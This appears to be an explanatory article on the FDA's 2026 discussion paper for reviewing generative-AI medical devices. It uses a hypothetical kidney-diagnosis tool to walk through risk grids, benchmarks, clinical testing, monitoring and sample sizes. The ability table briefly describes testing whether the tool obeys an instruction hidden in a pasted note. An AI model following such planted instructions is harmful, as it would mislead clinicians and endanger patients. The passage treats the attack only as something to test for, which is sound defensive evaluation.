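On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on how it might review generative-AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency accepts that its usual approach to software, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical for products that can receive and write almost any text. It describes an alternative based on medical training, in which a product would pass something like a doctor's exams, show how it performs on real cases, and then take further tests while people use it.

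None of this is in force. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither guidance nor policy, and it doesn't specify what evidence makers should submit. It leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the document describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the FDA document's ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may require new powers.

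### Where the idea came from

In November 2024, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI in medical devices. According to the FDA's summary, the committee wanted makers to report how consistent a product's output is, how often it invents things or makes other errors, and how serious those errors are. The committee recognised that makers might struggle to supply this information for products built on another company's foundation model. RAPS reports that members also wanted a central database where users could report errors.

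Some speakers at the public hearing wanted stricter rules. One of them, Dr Steinbrook, wanted the FDA to presume that some of these devices belong in class III, the highest risk class, according to the agency's record of the meeting. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI played a part in decisions or messages about their care. She said patients currently have no idea where it does, according to MedTech Dive.

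Several researchers have proposed treating models more like clinicians. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper cites Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's account of two recent studies, which concluded that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules. The studies proposed licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting instead.

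The FDA's version is narrower than a doctor's licence, which covers the whole of medicine. The agency would evaluate the product as users receive it, for the purpose its maker claims, and would not license a foundation model to practise.

### The risk grid

The FDA would first place each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the product acts, and the other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range from giving a health risk score to prescribing drugs without human involvement. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples:

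| What the product does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Between these rows is a product that takes action under a clinician's supervision.

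The FDA would judge how directive a product is by the substance of its advice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA also counts unnecessary escalation as harm, so a chatbot couldn't pass review by sending every user to hospital.

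The kidney tool described earlier reads a patient's record and gives a hospital doctor a list of possible causes of falling kidney function. Suppose the FDA treats it as a device because doctors can't tell which entries in the record the model relied on. The tool is close to the non-directive end of the activity axis because it gives only a plain list. It is fairly high on the harm axis because a doctor who overlooks a blocked urinary tract may leave the patient with permanent kidney damage.

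The tool's position changes if the doctor replies, "Which is most likely, and what should I do first?", because an answer such as "stop the ibuprofen today" tells the doctor what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is concerned about conversations that become more directive as they go on. The maker would therefore have to test realistic conversations or stop the tool from answering such questions.

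Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't settle whether a product is a device, how much evidence each position requires, or how the positions relate to classes I to III. The maker can't work out from the grid whether it needs a few hundred stored records or a clinical trial.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because makers may otherwise place similar products differently on the grid. It also worries that a small difference in position could cause a large jump in requirements, which would encourage makers to design products to avoid the stricter requirements instead of reducing risk. This worry is realistic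 because scribe makers already have a reason to leave out diagnostic suggestions to avoid device law.

### Ten abilities to test

The next step is benchmarking, which means testing the finished product on a large number of cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the FDA might want makers to test, depending on the product's purpose and risk. The questions in this table are hypothetical examples for the kidney tool.

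| Ability | Possible question for the kidney tool |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it draw attention to a potassium level of 7.0 mmol/L, which can stop the heart? |
| Staying within its purpose | Does it ignore a hidden instruction in a pasted note, while still answering proper kidney questions? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it point out that a missing urine test would help distinguish two causes? |
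| Clinical knowledge | Does it recognise the danger of ibuprofen for someone who also takes a diuretic and ramipril, a blood-pressure drug? |
| Gathering and analysing information | Does it find the enlarged prostate in an old note, or settle too soon on dehydration? |
| Calculation | Does it recognise that creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has doubled if one laboratory reports 1.0 mg/dL and the next 177 µmol/L? |
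| Communication | Can a tired junior doctor understand the list without being pushed towards one answer? |
| Consistency | Does it give the same causes if the notes arrive in a different order? |
| Performance across groups | Is it as accurate for women as for men? |
| Acting safely over several steps | Not needed, unless the tool can order tests |

This list would catch faults that a medical exam misses. A model can correctly answer questions about kidney disease and still misread units or follow an instruction hidden in a note.

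The FDA would expect the maker to set its methods and pass marks in advance. Lenz objects that the agency doesn't discuss how makers should write the design requirements that pass marks depend on. For example, if 5% of the test cases involve a blocked urinary tract, a tool that misses every blockage but gets everything else right will still score 95% overall. The kidney tool would need a separate pass mark for blockages, and someone would have to decide how many missed blockages are acceptable.

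Having many pass marks also creates a statistical problem. If a good tool has a 95% chance of passing each of nine tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Larger tests would reduce the role of luck, but unlimited retakes would not, because a poor tool with a 20% chance of passing by luck would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

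Someone other than the maker should therefore control the number of attempts. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test cases and run some of the tests. They could also keep the questions private. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because it would let reviewers compare products, though makers might then tune their products to it.

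The people marking the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's supplier. Innolitics reports that the same requirement would apply to a language model used as a judge. Independence removes one source of bias, but a judge can still miss errors that the marking criteria don't cover, as happened in Farrow and colleagues' experiment.

The Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather test whether a product can perform specific tasks in its intended use. That better describes what the tests can show, because the kidney tool could pass by finding enough of the causes in the test cases without being competent in kidney medicine.

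### Five ways to test on real cases

Benchmarks can't fully show how a product will work in a hospital, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, ordered by increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the kidney tool, they might work like this:

1. Retrospective evaluation: The tool reads the records of past patients whose diagnosis is now known, using only entries made before their doctors worked out the cause.
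2. Shadow deployment: The tool runs on current patients, but staff can't see its lists. This tests whether it copes with unfinished notes and late laboratory results.
3. Standardised patient interactions: Trained actors play patients. This suits a chatbot for patients better than the kidney tool, although doctors could use the tool during a simulated ward round.
4. Clinician adjudication: Specialists judge the tool's lists for real cases, perhaps without knowing which lists came from a doctor.
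5. Prospective study: Doctors use the tool on real patients, and researchers measure the results, ideally by comparing them with those of doctors randomly assigned to work without it.

Shadow deployment produces lists that someone still has to judge, so the maker would probably need clinician adjudication as well. Neither method can show whether doctors would notice a good suggestion or accept a bad one.

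The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. That seems reasonable for a product that gives low-risk advice. Skipping the study is harder to justify for the kidney tool, which can only help patients by changing what doctors do. Penda's study in Nairobi measured such an effect.

All five approaches need a standard for comparison. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". DHInsights considers it puzzling to set limits for accuracy, since human clinicians don't face a strict limit on mistakes.

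The FDA also asks how many cases makers would need. Suppose doctors include the true cause in their lists 85% of the time, and the kidney tool is equally good. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than 5 percentage points worse, the maker would need this many cases for the tool and the same number for the doctors:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 800

Testing the tool and the doctors on the same patients would usually reduce the required sample size. Narrowing the permitted gap to 2.5 points would quadruple it, to about 3,200.

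A tool that matches the median doctor may not be good enough, because doctors who are better than the median could do worse if they deferred to it. The right comparison also depends on where the hospital plans to use the tool. A tool as good as a typical general doctor might help a small hospital with no kidney specialist but add nothing in a kidney unit.

### Repeat tests and changes by the supplier

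Once the product is on sale, the maker could repeat the benchmark with the original pass marks and monitor the product for drift. Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real outputs. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this work.

Innolitics proposed nightly tests in 2024, partly to catch a supplier that changes its model without notice. These tests could detect a change within a day, but they would need a very low false-alarm rate. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the maker would have to investigate about 18 false alarms a year.

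Suppose the supplier then announces a new version of the kidney tool's foundation model. Arnold & Porter describe a range of possible rules, from having the tool's maker document the change in its own quality system to having the FDA authorise it first. A predetermined change control plan could sometimes replace a new submission.

Such a plan could work even when the maker doesn't know what the supplier will change, because it could specify repeatable benchmarks that any new version must pass instead of describing each change. For example, the maker might be allowed to adopt a new version if the kidney tool passed all nine relevant tests again and did no worse than before on a set of stored records. A new fault that the tests didn't cover would still go unnoticed.

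Covington reports that the FDA asks about contracts and technical controls that could help makers detect and respond to suppliers' updates.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications if the supplier agreed. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates.

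This would let an FDA reviewer examine information that the kidney tool's maker might never see. The FDA would not be approving the foundation model for any medical use, and the tool's maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier attract device makers as customers. That may persuade some suppliers, but medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business. A file also goes out of date when the model changes, so the commitment to announce updates may be its most useful part. The files would be confidential, so they wouldn't help hospitals choose between products.

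### Is a model enough like a doctor?

The FDA's argument for the comparison is that nobody can test either a doctor or an open-ended product on every situation.

But an exam is only part of the evidence that a doctor is competent. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision, while colleagues see how they handle uncertainty, fatigue and unfamiliar problems. And a foundation model can change after its exam while the product keeps its name, whereas the doctor who passes the exam is the same person who arrives on the ward.

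Doctors are also personally accountable. They can lose their licence and livelihood for reckless decisions, which gives them a reason to ask for help. A model can't be held accountable in this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company that sells the product.

Exams mostly test what a doctor would do, but the kidney tool's benefit depends on what people do with its list. In Bean and colleagues' trial, a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well members of the public did when they used it, and this may also be true for doctors who use a model.

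In other ways, a model is easier to test than a doctor. It can answer far more questions, and another hospital can repeat the test on the same version with the same settings. Regulators could therefore require much more evidence for a model than for a doctor.

A model should be tested on more cases than a doctor is, because a successful product will be used on far more patients than one doctor treats. If the kidney tool passes a 300-case exam without a serious error, its true error rate could still be 1%. At 50,000 uses a month, that would mean 500 serious errors a month. The FDA can sensibly follow the order of a doctor's training, with exams followed by supervised practice and re-examination, but a doctor's exam is a poor guide to how many cases a model should face.

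### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. This could substantially change what companies must prove and when.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a product on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics earns money by helping companies obtain FDA authorisation, and its representative proposed this trade at the 2024 meeting, so it isn't neutral. But Innolitics is right that no trial before sale can cover later changes to the model or the hospital.

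The drawback is that some patients encounter errors that a larger trial would have revealed. Suppose the kidney tool makes a serious error in 1 of every 200 uses. It would have a 22% chance of completing 300 test cases without one (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), but almost no chance of completing 3,000.

Now suppose the tool passes the smaller test and goes on sale. Clinicians review 500 of its outputs in the first month. The number of patients at risk depends on how many hospitals start using it:

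| First month of use | 50 hospitals | 2 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected serious errors | 250 | 10 |
| Share of outputs reviewed | 1% | 25% |
| Chance that the review includes a serious error | 92% | 92% |

The same amount of reviewing is equally likely to reveal the problem, but a release to two hospitals exposes patients to 240 fewer serious errors. The trade-off is therefore much better if a product starts at a few sites and expands only after it has done well. This is the idea behind the British commission's proposal for learner plates.

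The example assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 71%. And finding one error in 500 outputs might not persuade a hospital to stop using the tool.

The trade makes most sense for errors that are common enough for monitoring to find and mild enough for patients to recover from. It makes much less sense for a rare error that could kill, because it might not appear in the reviewed sample until it had harmed several people.

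Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed the agency to authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remained, if data collected after sale could answer them. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. That reluctance may be sensible if the agency doubts that makers will collect the data, or that it could get a popular product off the market if the results were bad.

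An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO, which MedTech Dive reports includes generative-AI devices, may provide some practical experience. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Giese (2026) describes the selection of an "agentic" therapy product, one that can plan and carry out several steps, from the company Limbic. Giese highlights Limbic's public evidence on clinical testing, monitoring after sale and preparing for changes to the foundation model, but selection for the pilot doesn't prove that the product works.

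### Who wants what

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and the advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument is strong for testing before sale, when only the developer has the product, but weaker for monitoring, which needs the hospital's records. For a product like the kidney tool, "the developer" can also mean two companies, its maker and the foundation model's supplier.

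The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, healthcare systems and suppliers of foundation models, wants the risk grid to determine what evidence a product needs, but not its legal risk class or route to market. It also wants the FDA to work with industry and standards bodies on the tests. Companies know a lot about how their products fail, but they benefit from easy tests, so outside experts would need real influence over the passing scores.

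The Chamber and the FDA also differ over products for patients. The FDA is considering whether these products carry more risk because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber doesn't want the agency to presume that they do. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at their next appointment with one that tells them to change their medicine immediately. The contrast is fair, since a doctor can correct the information before anyone acts on it. When no professional checks the answer first, the FDA's concern is well founded, because participants in Bean and colleagues' trial chose poorly among a model's suggestions.

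Formal rules could take some time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later. During that period, the agency shaped policy through decisions on individual products. It approved the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. Taylor reports that the FDA intends to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, which suggests a faster pace this time. Until then, the maker of a product like the kidney tool would have to agree on its tests with FDA reviewers under the existing rules, and the first such agreements could influence what later makers have to show.
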